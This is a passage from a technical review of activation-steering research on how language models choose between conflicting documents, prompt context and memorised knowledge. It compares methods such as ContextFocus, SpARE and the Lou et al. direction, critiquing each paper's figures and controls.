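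The researchers also found about 156 MLP neurons in Qwen, mostly in layers 11 to 14, whose activity predicts document choice. These neurons' contributions to the residual stream along v separated the two kinds of answers with an AUROC of 0.934, compared with an average of 0.536 for random sets of neurons from the same layers.

The signal from these neurons was stronger when the documents contradicted each other than when the prompt contained the same document twice, a document and its paraphrase, or only one document. The difference remained on questions the model could not answer without the documents. It therefore does not depend only on prompt length or on a clash with the model's memory. Zhao and colleagues did not use these controls for their conflict probes.

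Even so, the choice may begin before these neurons signal it. In a follow-up on 30 questions, the logit lens showed a preference for one answer by about layer 4 or 5, while the neurons' signal appeared around layer 11. The paper concludes that the direction reflects a preference that already exists.

### Getting the model to mention the disagreement

Changing which document the model uses does not make it tell the user that the documents disagree. Qwen mentioned the conflict in only 35% of 1,500 responses, even though the prompt included an instruction to do so. The researchers looked for a second direction by comparing responses that mentioned the conflict with ones that only gave an answer.

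This direction worked best at layer 17, just before the response begins, and was less accurate than the one for document choice. Its AUROC on new questions was 0.77, or 0.86 when the researchers counted only responses that also refused to pick a side. In Gemma, a separately fitted direction also worked best before the response, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.91. The signal comes early enough to be used as a warning that the model is about to respond without mentioning that the documents disagree.

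The researchers then steered Qwen on 109 prompts where it had given a one-sided answer despite the instruction. Adding the direction at layer 17 made it mention the conflict in up to 29 of them. A second direction at layer 23, fitted to stop the model from picking a side, raised the number to 46, but 56 responses remained one-sided.

All 109 prompts contained a real disagreement, so anyone building a system would still have to check how often the same edit makes the model report a conflict between documents that agree. This steering was not tried in Gemma.

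### Steering against position bias

When several documents disagree, a model may rely on whichever comes first. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* measures this position bias in summaries, where the model should cover every document. For each document, the paper measures how much adding it to different sets of the others raises the summary's probability under a small separate model. It averages these gains into a Shapley value, then converts the values into each document's share of the contribution.

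In Llama-3.1-8B, the first document accounted for 69% of the total on questions about different people or things with the same name. These questions have about three documents each, so an equal share would be about a third. Shuffling the documents did not remove the advantage of the first position.

The researchers traced this bias to the activation at the last prompt token. For a prompt with K documents, they ran the model once with all of them, giving the activation c, and once with each document alone, giving a₁ to a_K. The average of the single-document activations is the neutral centre:

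μ = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K) / K

At every layer, c − μ pointed towards the first document's activation. If the model used all the documents equally, c should not lean towards any one of them. For each model, the researchers averaged μ − c over 20% of the data, scaled the result to length 1 and added it to the residual stream on the other 80%. The calibration and test data come from the same dataset, so the experiment does not test transfer to other datasets.

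They compared this direction with Context-Aware Steering, which increases the model's reliance on the context as a whole. Each cell gives the scores without steering, with Context-Aware Steering and with the neutral-centre direction applied at every token. Reasoning tasks are scored by accuracy (%), so higher is better. Summaries are scored by imbalance, from 0 (equal shares) to 100, so lower is better.

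| Kind of conflict | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: faulty inference | 24.8 / 34.2 / 37.0 | 35.7 / 42.1 / 45.7 |
| Reasoning: misinformation | 27.5 / 31.8 / 35.4 | 51.8 / 52.6 / 56.0 |
| Reasoning: facts that change over time | 19.5 / 34.7 / 38.7 | 63.2 / 65.5 / 64.1 |
| Summary: same name | 41.5 / 35.7 / 30.8 | 39.8 / 33.4 / 28.8 |
| Summary: level of detail | 34.4 / 28.7 / 25.8 | 21.8 / 23.9 / 24.0 |
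| Summary: perspective | 36.9 / 33.5 / 27.7 | 34.5 / 31.3 / 32.0 |

With two documents, the imbalance score is the difference between their shares. A fall from 41.5 to 30.8 would mean the split changed from about 71% and 29% to 65% and 35%, so steering reduces the bias but much of it remains.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the neutral-centre direction beat Context-Aware Steering on all six kinds of conflict. But Context-Aware Steering alone achieved between half and four-fifths of the gain in accuracy on the reasoning tasks. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the model using the documents more, rather than using them more evenly.

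The results for GPT-OSS-20B are mixed. Both methods made summaries with different levels of detail less balanced, and Context-Aware Steering was slightly better on perspective and on facts that change over time. The researchers explain the last result by saying that such questions require the model to use every dated document evenly, which general amplification encourages. This explanation is not convincing, because the neutral-centre direction should also make the model use the documents evenly.

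The direction may also represent more than position. Each prompt behind μ contains one document, while each prompt behind c contains several that disagree, so moving from c towards μ could also make the prompt look shorter or free of conflict. A cleaner contrast would keep all the documents in every prompt and change only their order. If μ were the average activation over all orders and c the activation for one order, their difference would isolate the effect of position.

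## One direction tested on other datasets, retrieval, memory and rule following

ContextFocus tested its NQSwap steering direction on one other dataset, ConFiQA. Lou, Hu and colleagues tested transfer more widely in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*. They fitted one direction on NQSwap and applied it to four other knowledge-conflict datasets and seven benchmarks of retrieval, long conversations and instruction following. They conclude that the direction captures a general preference for information from the prompt.

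### The same question with and without a false passage

Each question appears in two prompts. The clean prompt contains only the question, such as "What is the capital of France?", and the conflict prompt puts a false statement about Lyon before it. The direction is the difference between the average activations at one layer:

v = mean(h, question only) − mean(h, false passage and question)

Adding αv at that layer steers the model towards memory if α is positive and towards context if α is negative. If v keeps its original length, α = 1 cancels the average effect of the passage, and α = −1 doubles it. Suppose the average activations are (5, 1) for the clean prompts and (3, 4) for the conflict prompts, so v = (2, −3). If a conflict prompt has the activation (4, 4), α = 1 moves it to (6, 1) and α = −1 moves it to (2, 7).

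Lou and colleagues fitted v on questions that the model answered correctly in five wordings without a passage, but answered from a false passage when given one. The model also had to answer the test questions correctly without a passage, so steering could in principle bring the share of memorised answers close to 100%.

Apart from its sign, v is almost the same as the passage-only vector that Anand and colleagues tested as one half of ContextFocus. The main differences are the stricter choice of questions and the method for choosing a layer.

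### Choosing the layer and the token

Lou and colleagues compute the cosine between the two averages at every layer and pick the layer where it is lowest, whereas Anand and colleagues chose the layer by steering performance. In the example above, the cosine is 0.75. A layer with the averages (5, 1) and (4, 2) would have a cosine of 0.96, so it would not be picked. They exclude the last layer when the angle between its averages only reflects the different answers the model is about to give.

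This method selected layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in both Gemma2-9B and Mistral-7B, and 21 in Qwen3-8B. To check the selection, the researchers steered at each layer and found that layers with a lower cosine generally gave stronger control. But the cosine measures how much a passage changes the activation's direction, not whether that change is related to source choice, so the method might select the same layer with an irrelevant passage.

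The paper describes editing the last token of the prompt. NQSwap prompts end in "Answer:", but the paper's comparison of token positions lists the main results under the last token of the question. Editing the "answer-final" token instead, which is probably the end of "Answer:", raised memorised answers from 56.8% to 65.6% in Llama and from 59.0% to 63.9% in Mistral, but did worse in the other six comparisons.

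The researchers also tried editing the residual stream between a layer's attention block and its MLP. In Gemma, this cut memorised answers from 80.9% to 33.8%, but in Mistral it raised contextual answers from 60.2% to 71.1%. The paper bolds the lower Mistral figure as the better one. No setting was best for all four models.

### Results on NQSwap and MacNoise

The scoring searches the first 256 tokens of the output for both candidate answers. An output counts as memorised or contextual only if it contains exactly one of them. A reply such as "The first comic was published in 1984, not 1999" therefore counts as neither kind of success, though a user might find it the most helpful.

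The next two tables compare the direction with six other methods. CSKS, from *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025), uses small models to shift a larger model's predictions. The first table shows the percentage of memorised answers when steering towards memory, with NQSwap before the slash and MacNoise after it.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma2-9B | Mistral-7B |
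|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.7 / 46.1 | 46.5 / 50.8 | 32.8 / 45.5 | 42.2 / 50.3 |
| ContextFocus | 44.6 / 50.2 | 49.1 / 52.5 | 45.2 / 51.3 | 47.7 / 54.2 |
| Direction from Minder and colleagues | 53.5 / 55.2 | 50.8 / 53.1 | 58.6 / 59.4 | 52.1 / 56.8 |
| CSKS | 52.4 / 53.7 | 51.7 / 53.8 | 66.3 / 63.6 | 54.3 / 58.4 |
| CK-PLUG | 54.5 / 55.7 | 52.9 / 53.4 | 74.7 / 69.5 | 56.2 / 59.7 |
| JuICE | 53.4 / 53.2 | 53.3 / 56.1 | 78.4 / 74.2 | 57.1 / 60.5 |
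| SpARE | 58.7 / 59.5 | 49.2 / 52.3 | 77.3 / 72.3 | 55.4 / 57.6 |
| Direction from Lou and colleagues | 56.8 / 57.5 | 54.6 / 54.5 | 80.9 / 76.9 | 59.0 / 61.6 |

The second table gives contextual answers (%) when steering towards context.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.4 / 27.3 | 36.7 / 22.2 | 52.6 / 25.4 | 45.8 / 23.8 |
| ContextFocus | 56.8 / 31.5 | 42.3 / 25.7 | 58.1 / 29.3 | 51.2 / 27.1 |
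| Direction from Minder and colleagues | 52.3 / 30.1 | 46.1 / 27.4 | 60.7 / 32.5 | 54.6 / 28.6 |
| CSKS | 57.2 / 32.2 | 49.7 / 30.1 | 62.9 / 35.4 | 56.8 / 29.7 |
| CK-PLUG | 53.4 / 30.9 | 55.2 / 29.5 | 64.3 / 37.7 | 57.7 / 30.2 |
| JuICE | 54.5 / 34.0 | 48.4 / 34.2 | 66.9 / 38.5 | 58.3 / 30.4 |
| SpARE | 52.7 / 30.9 | 54.4 / 34.3 | 68.3 / 42.4 | 55.9 / 29.2 |
| Direction from Lou and colleagues | 55.5 / 32.8 | 56.0 / 35.1 | 65.4 / 40.6 | 60.2 / 31.1 |

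The new direction has the highest score in 9 of these 16 comparisons. The paper also marks the direction's 55.5% for Llama on NQSwap as the best, but CSKS and ContextFocus both scored higher. Averaged over models and datasets, the new direction leads JuICE and SpARE by about 2 points when steering towards memory and 1 point when steering towards context. One vector at one layer therefore does about as well as these more complicated methods.

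Its average lead over ContextFocus is larger, at 13 points towards memory and 7 towards context. Because the two vectors come from such similar contrasts, differences in layer, steering strength or number of edited tokens may explain much of that gap. It also leads the direction from Minder and colleagues, by 8 points towards memory and 6 towards context.

This comparison may understate how well SpARE works. On NQSwap with Llama-3.1-8B, SpARE raised memorised answers by 25 points but contextual answers by only 3. Zhang and colleagues found that it switched about half of this model's memorised answers to contextual ones, and the same rate here would add about 16 points. The tests differ in their prompts and scoring, and Zhao and colleagues originally put three example questions in every prompt, so a small lead over SpARE in one setup is weak evidence that another method is better.

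The paper's results table also swaps the credits for JuICE, by Li and colleagues, and PH3, from *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. It credits CK-PLUG to the SpARE paper instead of *Parameters vs. Context*. These errors do not change the scores.

As a control, Lou and colleagues steered with a direction from a random split of the data, and every rate stayed within 1.5 points of its unsteered value. But if this direction is the difference between the averages of two random halves, the averages nearly cancel and the vector is very short. Unless the researchers rescaled it, multiplying it by the same α makes a much smaller edit, which would have little effect in any direction.

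Steering towards memory kept working as the evidence for the false answer grew. It raised Llama's share of memorised answers on NQSwap from 33.7% to 56.8% with one piece of context, and from 17.1% to 47.9% with eight. Steering towards context had fewer answers left to change, and its gain fell from 6 points to 1.

The results by question difficulty are inconsistent with the overall result. With steering, Llama gave contextual answers to 55.5% of questions in the whole test set, but to 56.2% of easy questions, 57.3% of medium ones and 74.3% of hard ones. The overall rate can't be lower than all three if these groups make up the test set.

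### Transfer to other formats, relations and datasets

The researchers first changed the format of the conflict, fitting a direction on ParaConflict's single false sentences and testing it on the false paragraphs. In all four models, the direction usually made the intended answer more common. This partly fills a gap left by JuICE, whose selection examples already included false paragraphs.

The researchers next tested other kinds of fact with CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits to a model's stored facts. One prompt contains the claim that Mahmoud Fawzi is a citizen of Germany, followed by the unfinished sentence "Mahmoud Fawzi has a citizenship from". The researchers fitted a separate direction for each of six relations (citizenship, manufacturer, occupation, religion, sport and original broadcaster) and tested it on the other five. They report transfer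 across all six, so a direction does not depend on the subject matter of the relation it was fitted on.

The hardest test of this kind applies the NQSwap direction to other datasets. One of these, MemoTrap, pairs familiar sayings with an instruction that changes the ending. For example, the model is given "Absence makes the heart grow" and told to end the quote with "heavy". The memorised ending is "fonder" and the contextual one is "heavy". MemoTrap has no passages containing false claims, so its conflict is closer to the one between memory and instructions that Minder and colleagues studied.

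Each cell gives the percentage of intended answers without and with steering.

| Model and direction | MacNoise | ParaConflict | CounterFact | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, memory | 46.2 → 60.0 | 15.8 → 83.9 | 35.7 → 38.9 | 66.7 → 75.4 |
| Gemma2-9B, memory | 45.5 → 77.6 | 27.6 → 92.8 | 48.0 → 76.8 | 76.1 → 78.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, memory | 50.4 → 56.4 | 2.4 → 27.4 | 26.3 → 39.8 | 83.8 → 85.8 |
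| Mistral-7B, memory | 51.0 → 61.6 | 3.4 → 21.4 | 32.4 → 45.5 | 70.3 → 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, context | 27.0 → 34.1 | 81.4 → 90.8 | 60.0 → 60.7 | 30.0 → 53.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, context | 25.6 → 43.0 | 70.4 → 92.8 | 48.1 → 73.3 | 16.2 → 20.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, context | 22.6 → 33.7 | 95.8 → 96.5 | 67.1 → 72.7 | 5.3 → 13.4 |
| Mistral-7B, context | 23.8 → 45.0 | 92.9 → 94.7 | 65.2 → 71.9 | 27.5 → 48.4 |

All 32 scores rose. On MacNoise, the NQSwap direction did about as well as a direction fitted on MacNoise, and in Mistral it produced more contextual answers (45.0% against 31.1%).

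The effect varies widely across models and datasets. In Llama, memorised answers rose by 68 points on ParaConflict but by only 3 on CounterFact. CounterFact uses unfinished sentences and NQSwap uses questions, but this difference cannot fully explain Llama's small gain, since memorised answers rose by 13 to 29 points on CounterFact in the other three models. On ParaConflict, they rose by only 25 points in Qwen and 18 in Mistral.

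*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) compared a Llama and a Qwen model on many other behaviours and found that how well steering works depends mostly on the dataset. In the results above, the model also matters a great deal, so a good score with one model and dataset is a poor predictor of the score with another.

### How many outputs were still valid

Two other tables in the same paper give different figures for this transfer. Llama's rate of memorised answers on CounterFact is 48.1% in one and 54.4% in the other, instead of 38.9%. The 48.1% was obtained with α = 3.0, whereas α was 1.6 for ParaConflict and MacNoise and 2.8 for MemoTrap. Yet the researchers write that they chose α on NQSwap alone. If they tuned it for each dataset, only the direction transferred, not its strength.

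The same table shows that strong steering reduced the number of valid outputs. On MacNoise, 749 of 1,047 outputs were valid at α = 1.6, but only 159 at α = 2.0. If the percentages cover only valid outputs, they leave out the outputs that steering made invalid. The last column below shows the percentages recalculated with every invalid output counted as a failure.

| Dataset and direction | No steering (%) | Steered, valid outputs (%) | Valid outputs | Steered, all outputs (%) |
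|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict, memory | 15.9 | 85.6 | 1,687 of 1,711 | 84.4 |
| MacNoise, memory | 46.7 | 72.4 | 749 of 1,047 | 51.8 |
| MemoTrap, memory | 67.0 | 85.6 | 465 of 624 | 63.8 |
| CounterFact, memory | 36.1 | 48.1 | 1,565 of 2,160 | 34.9 |
| ParaConflict, context | 81.8 | 98.8 | 1,292 of 1,711 | 74.6 |
| MacNoise, context | 27.3 | 43.8 | 706 of 1,047 | 29.5 |
| MemoTrap, context | 30.1 | 58.0 | 571 of 624 | 53.1 |
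| CounterFact, context | 60.8 | 63.0 | 2,005 of 2,160 | 58.5 |

On this reading, four of the eight gains become losses. The large effect towards memory on ParaConflict is almost unchanged, and most of the effect towards context on MemoTrap remains. A lower α might keep more outputs valid without reducing the rate much, since α = 1.2 gave nearly the same rate on MacNoise (71.1%) with 100 more valid outputs.

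Steering also failed on some individual questions. After a false statement that George V Coast is in Africa, the model still answered "Africa" at α = 3.0, although its memorised answer was Antarctica. In another case, steering towards memory produced a sentence with both singers' names, one of them labelled "the parametric answer". A model is unlikely to use this research term unprompted, so the example may be a paraphrase of the output.

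### Retrieval, long conversations and rules

Lou and colleagues then applied the NQSwap direction, with its layer and α unchanged, to three groups of benchmarks:

- RGB and CRAG contain retrieved documents. The RGB questions are knowledge conflicts with up to three false passages each, while CRAG's web pages may be outdated or only partly relevant.
- LoCoMo, LoCoMo-Plus and LongMemEval ask about earlier conversations. Researchers call these memory benchmarks, but the conversations are in the prompt, so the answers come from context and not from the model's weights.
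- IFEval and FollowBench test whether the output obeys instructions, for example about its length or layout.

The table gives each benchmark's own score without and with steering.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 81.0 → 86.0 |
| CRAG | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 27.3 → 28.5 |
| LoCoMo | 8.5 → 13.2 | 9.8 → 13.1 | 8.8 → 10.5 | 9.4 → 10.7 |
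| LoCoMo-Plus | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 32.7 → 35.9 |
| LongMemEval | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 40.2 → 41.6 |
| IFEval | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 | 29.2 → 30.5 | 25.1 → 29.4 |
| FollowBench | 14.5 → 14.9 | 15.7 → 18.3 | 16.1 → 17.0 | 14.9 → 15.9 |

Llama, Gemma and Mistral all gain most on RGB, the benchmark most like NQSwap. Answers on RGB are scored as correct when they match the false passage. In one example, steering changed the answer for who won the 2017 French presidential election from Emmanuel Macron to Marine Le Pen, which counts as an improvement. RGB has only 100 questions, so Llama's gain of 20 points means 20 more answers that agree with a false passage.

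The other six benchmarks support the broader claim better, because in most of their questions the prompt does not contradict what the model learned in training. For example, a model could not have already learned where a LoCoMo character went diving. All 24 scores on these benchmarks improved, 22 of them by less than 5 points. A score of 25% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, though comparing the same questions before and after steering reduces the uncertainty. The improvement across all 24 scores is more convincing than any single change.

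The direction beat ContextFocus and JuICE on every benchmark, and JuICE lowered 23 of the 28 scores. CK-PLUG was closer, and on LongMemEval it scored 46.8% with Llama and 44.1% with Qwen, higher than the 45.4% and 43.8% that the paper prints in bold.

A summary of Llama's results also overstates several gains, including IFEval (listed as 3.0 points, but the score rose by 1.4) and LoCoMo-Plus (listed as 5.0, but the score rose by 4.0). The worked examples list improvements at positive α, which should steer towards memory. But the RGB examples clearly moved towards the passage, so the sign is probably reversed there.

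### The cost without a conflict

To measure side effects, the researchers steered the model on questions without a conflicting passage, all of which it had answered correctly without steering. The table gives its accuracy (%) with steering.

| Direction | ParaConflict | MacNoise | MemoTrap | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards memory | 98.0 | 80.8 | 84.2 | 88.8 |
| Towards context | 85.5 | 86.7 | 91.1 | 91.7 |

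Steering lost between 2 and 19 points. KPI lost less in its own test (1 to 5 points), though on other prompts.

Steering towards memory harms answers that already come from memory. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that the activations for a prompt without a passage are already where α = 1 would bring those of the average conflict prompt, so adding 1.6v pushes them well past any normal activation. SpARE's limit on added features is meant to prevent this.

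### Knowledge selection or sensitivity to any passage?

Only one of the two sets of prompts used to compute v includes passages, and those passages contradict the model's memory. To separate the effect of having a passage from the effect of the contradiction, Lou and colleagues built two more directions from NQSwap. One subtracts prompts whose passage agrees with memory, and the other subtracts prompts with an irrelevant passage, taken from the next question in the dataset. Neither kind of prompt contains a knowledge conflict.

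Each cell gives the gain in percentage points over no steering, for ParaConflict, MacNoise, MemoTrap and CounterFact in that order.

| Passage behind the direction | Towards memory | Towards context |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | 70.6 / 27.3 / 17.0 / 18.4 | 14.8 / 17.1 / 27.3 / 3.3 |
| Agreeing | 56.7 / 20.9 / 4.6 / 10.1 | 2.7 / 3.8 / 20.2 / −3.2 |
| Irrelevant | 58.1 / 15.9 / 8.2 / 13.1 | 1.5 / 6.6 / 17.8 / −5.7 |

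The direction from conflicting passages did best on every dataset, which the researchers take as evidence for knowledge selection. But when steering towards memory, the other two directions achieved about 70% of its average gain without any conflict in their data. Much of this effect may come from making the prompt look as though it had no passage. When steering towards context, they achieved only about a third of its average gain, so the conflict seems to contribute more there.

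The three directions also point almost the same way, with cosines between 0.875 and 0.899. Some of this similarity is expected, because each direction is the difference between its own average and a shared average over question-only prompts. If all the averages were independent vectors of equal length, the cosines would still be about 0.5, well below the measured values.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, show why comparing a direction with similar ones is a stricter test than comparing it with random ones. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Both vectors changed the models' answers, but each moved the scores for both theories by about the same amount. The vectors mostly encoded a request to apply some ethical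 framework, which a comparison with random vectors could not have revealed.

Their method splits two vectors of equal length into a shared part and a part that distinguishes them:

s = (v₁ + v₂) / 2

d = (v₁ − v₂) / 2

If the cosine between the vectors is c, then d accounts for (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. This share was 5 to 8% for the ethical vectors, and it is 5 to 6% for the direction from conflicting passages compared with either control. But the controls here did not steer equally well, so this small part may matter, provided that the three vectors were tested at comparable strengths.

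Subtracting the average activation for agreeing passages from the average for conflicting passages would give a cleaner direction. Both sets of prompts contain a passage about the question, so the effect of having a passage at all would cancel out. The researchers already have both averages, so this test would need no new data for fitting.

Running the two controls on LoCoMo and IFEval would also help. Lou and colleagues argue both that the direction is more than sensitivity to context and that it improves tasks without a factual conflict. These claims are in tension, because a model needs to use its context on LoCoMo but has no memorised answer to reject. If a direction built from irrelevant passages improved these tasks just as much, the gains would be weak evidence that the original direction affects which source the model chooses.

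### Other models and other sources

The researchers refitted the direction, its layer and α for each of the four models and never transferred a direction from one to another, so the agreement between models is replication. They also swept α in four larger instruction-tuned models. As α rose, memorised answers generally became more common and contextual answers less common.

*Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) studies knowledge that reaches a model either in the prompt or through LoRA, a small set of added weights. For each route, the researchers compared activations at the final prompt position with and without a conflict, and kept the part of the change perpendicular to the original activation. This gave two directions, each of which steered the model towards its own source when the prompt, the added weights and the original weights all disagreed. There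 may be no single direction for "external knowledge", even though one direction covers many kinds of prompts.

### An outside test, and the case for a gate

Zhao and Wu (2026), in *TASK Memory*, tested the direction from Lou and colleagues on five models. Each prompt contained a note with an updated fact, which the model should use only when the question is about the same person or thing. Their score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on two kinds of questions about the note and the share of correct answers to other questions that the model retains, so it drops if the model overuses the note.

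On CounterFact and zsRE, another set of factual questions, steering changed this score by between −0.7 and +1.7 points compared with the note alone. The effect may be small partly because the steering was weak. Zhao and Wu chose a strength of α = 0.125 on Qwen3-8B and kept it for the other models, whereas Lou and colleagues used values above 1 and tuned them for each model. But stronger steering towards context would probably also make the model apply the note to the wrong questions more often. Another ungated direction raised such errors from 39.2% to 43.5% in Qwen3-8B on CounterFact.

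Zhao and Wu instead trained two vectors for each note, one for using it and one for ignoring it. A gate chooses between them by checking whether the activations match the note's subject. With this gate, Qwen3-8B used the note for 96.7% of reworded questions about it, up from 88.2%, and applied it to the wrong question in only 7.5% of cases. The overall score rose from 0.811 to 0.919.

Most of this gain did not need separate vectors for each note. When Zhao and Wu replaced them with the average over all 300 notes and kept the gate, the score was still 0.909. A shared direction can therefore work well across facts if a separate mechanism sets which way to push for each question.

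## Source authority: whether the unedited model uses the direction that steers it

Lou and colleagues changed which source a model follows by adding a vector to its activations. An added vector can do this even if the unedited model chooses between the sources in some other way. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, therefore separate three claims about a direction in the residual stream:

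- Decodability means that a classifier can recover a property from the activation's value along the direction.
- Steerability means that adding a multiple of the direction changes the answer.
- Causal use means that differences along the direction in unedited runs contribute to the model's answer.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly argues that a working steering vector lets the experimenter control the model, but does not show that the model computes with the concept the vector is named after.

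### One false claim in two wordings

In the colour task, each prompt includes a false claim about the colour of a familiar thing, followed by an unfinished sentence about its colour. For example, a high-authority prompt contains "The grass is definitely purple," while a low-authority prompt contains "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." Both end in "The grass is", and Shih and colleagues compare the model's scores for twelve colours as the next token. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer followed the context 90% of the time with high authority and 14% with low authority, a difference called the authority gap.

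The direction was estimated from prompts where context and memory agree, such as a firm statement that the grass is green and a rumour that it is green. At each layer, d is the average activation for high-authority prompts minus the average for low-authority prompts, both taken at the final prompt position. The vector s is d scaled to length 1.

The 200 pairs covered 36 subjects. Because the correct answer is the same in both halves of a pair, d should not favour a particular colour or encode which source the model followed in a conflict. It could still reflect the model's confidence in the answer it is about to give, since a firm statement might also raise that confidence.

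Adding 4d at layer 21 raised context following on low-authority prompts from 14% to 76%, and subtracting 3d on high-authority prompts lowered it from 90% to 6%. A random vector of the same length had a much smaller effect. Directions from other cues, such as the source's credibility or a consensus, also worked on prompts with different cues. But changing first-person confidence from "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" shifted Qwen's answers by only about 1 percentage point, and the resulting direction steered weakly.

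These edits are three to four times as large as the average difference between the two wordings, so they may push the activation further than any change of wording would. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found a more extreme case in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They steered Qwen to put verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate into Spanish, using vectors 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change in activation. These vectors achieved 54% and 82% of a reference effect, but less than 2% when scaled down to the natural length.

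### Exchanging the values that occur naturally

To test causal use, Shih and colleagues interchanged values between the two wordings of the same false claim, with the kind of edit that Minder and colleagues used in training. With z = s·h as the activation's value along the authority direction, the low-authority prompt receives the value from its high-authority partner:

h′ = h_L + (z_H − z_L)s

Suppose s = (1, 0), h_L = (2, 5) and h_H = (6, 1). The edited low-authority activation is (6, 5), and the reverse swap turns the high-authority activation into (2, 1).

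They repeated the swap at eight layers in one run, every second layer from 10 to 24 in Qwen and Llama and from 12 to 26 in OLMo. Swapping at only one layer had a smaller effect, possibly because later attention layers can attend to "unverified rumor" in the passage again and restore the original value.

The score, gap closure, adds the effects of both swaps and divides by the authority gap. If p_H and p_L are the unedited rates of following the context, and the arrows show which prompt receives which value, then

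gap closure = [(p_L←H − p_L) + (p_H − p_H←L)] / (p_H − p_L)

For example, let p_H = 0.9 and p_L = 0.1. If the swaps raise the low rate to 0.4 and lower the high rate to 0.7, gap closure is (0.3 + 0.2) / 0.8 = 62.5%. If they completely reversed the two rates, it would be (0.8 + 0.8) / 0.8 = 200%. Because gap closure adds the effects of both swaps, the average effect of one swap is half the reported figure.

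| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closure (%) | 68 | 56 | 30 |
| 95% confidence interval | 61 to 75 | 48 to 64 | 25 to 37 |
| Average effect of one swap (% of the gap) | 34 | 28 | 15 |

The abstract describes the first row as the share of the authority-induced shift that the interchange reproduces, which makes the effect of a single swap sound twice as large as it is. Even in Qwen, an average swap leaves about two-thirds of the gap. Other directions, layers or token positions may carry the rest of authority's effect.

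These swaps are still better evidence of causal use than steering, because the swapped values come from unedited runs and the direction comes from prompts without a conflict. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, trained their context-sensitivity direction to change the answer. The main colour test reused the 36 subjects used to find the direction, but in a separate test on 24 new subjects, swapping along one direction closed 65% of the gap in Qwen.

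### How specific the effect is to authority

Swapping along random directions did almost nothing. This is a weak control because activations vary little along most directions, which leaves little to swap. Shih and colleagues also used two stricter controls. Covariance-matched controls are differences between real activations with the authority component removed. Matched-spectrum controls are random directions weighted towards those along which activations vary most.

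Qwen clearly passes both tests. In the paper's main table, its effect is 18 times that of the strongest covariance-matched control, but the appendix gives 0.35 against 0.049, a ratio of about 7. The ratio for the matched-spectrum controls is also 7. Llama and OLMo exceed the strongest covariance-matched control by factors of 2.9 and 2.2, but Llama exceeds the strongest matched-spectrum control by a factor of only 1.2, and OLMo does so only marginally. Llama's factor of 1.2 implies that a direction with no authority component closed about 47% of its gap. Therefore, only the Qwen results are strong evidence that the effect is specific to authority. The other models may have been at a disadvantage, since the researchers chose the layers in Qwen and used similar relative depths in the others.

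They also tested whether authority occupies more than one dimension. They added up to three more directions, taken from the differences between high- and low-authority conflict prompts, and tested them on the 24 new subjects. Gap closure rose from 65% with one direction to 138% with two and 167% with four.

The extra directions failed the specificity test. When the researchers shuffled the authority labels before choosing directions, the resulting sets of two did at least as well as the real pair in all 99 draws, and the sets of four did at least as well as the real four in 66 of 99. This is probably because swapping more directions copies more of everything in the other prompt's activation, including information about the answer the model is about to give. Swapping whole activations in the late layers would largely copy that answer, whatever the role of authority.

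### Transferring a direction and transferring values

An interchange needs a direction and a value to insert along it, and either could come from another task. Shih and colleagues built a second task about what objects are made of, with twelve materials as possible answers. Authority changed Qwen's rate of following the context by 56 percentage points on this task. They fitted a direction on 48 objects and tested it on 84 others.

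| Task tested | Direction fitted on | Values taken from | Gap closure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Materials | Materials | 57 |
| Materials | Colours | Materials | 9 |
| Materials | Materials | Colours | 68 |
| Colours | Colours | Colours | 74 |
| Colours | Materials | Colours | 21 |

The colour direction barely worked on materials. The best control closed 4% of the gap, and the confidence interval for the difference starts at zero. The material direction did better on colours, beating its best control by about 20 percentage points. (The 74% comes from a separate run from the earlier 68%.)

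Direction transfer looks weaker here than in the additive steering of Lou and colleagues, partly because an interchange is less forgiving. Suppose the natural difference between two prompts has size Δ and lies entirely along the native direction, and an imported direction has cosine c with it. The difference along the imported direction is then cΔ, and swapping it moves the native value by only

c × cΔ = c²Δ

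With a cosine of 0.5, the native value moves by only a quarter of the natural difference. Additive steering can compensate for this small shift with a larger α, but an interchange cannot. A stronger push along the colour direction might therefore still work on materials, despite the 9% result.

Closure was 68% with colour values and 57% with native ones, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this is not a clear improvement. In the main control, which broke the match between values and authority levels, closure fell to 8%. The researchers first rescaled the colour values to match the material ones, but the unscaled values did about as well (76%), and so did one average value per authority level and layer (70% from colours, 77% from materials). The result therefore does not require a detailed correspondence between the tasks. The transferred information may be little more than a number that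 is high or low on a similar scale in both.

The averages seem to come from prompts where context and memory agree. If so, they contain no choice between the two sources. This helps with one doubt about the colour experiment, where a value copied from a late layer could carry the other prompt's choice of source.

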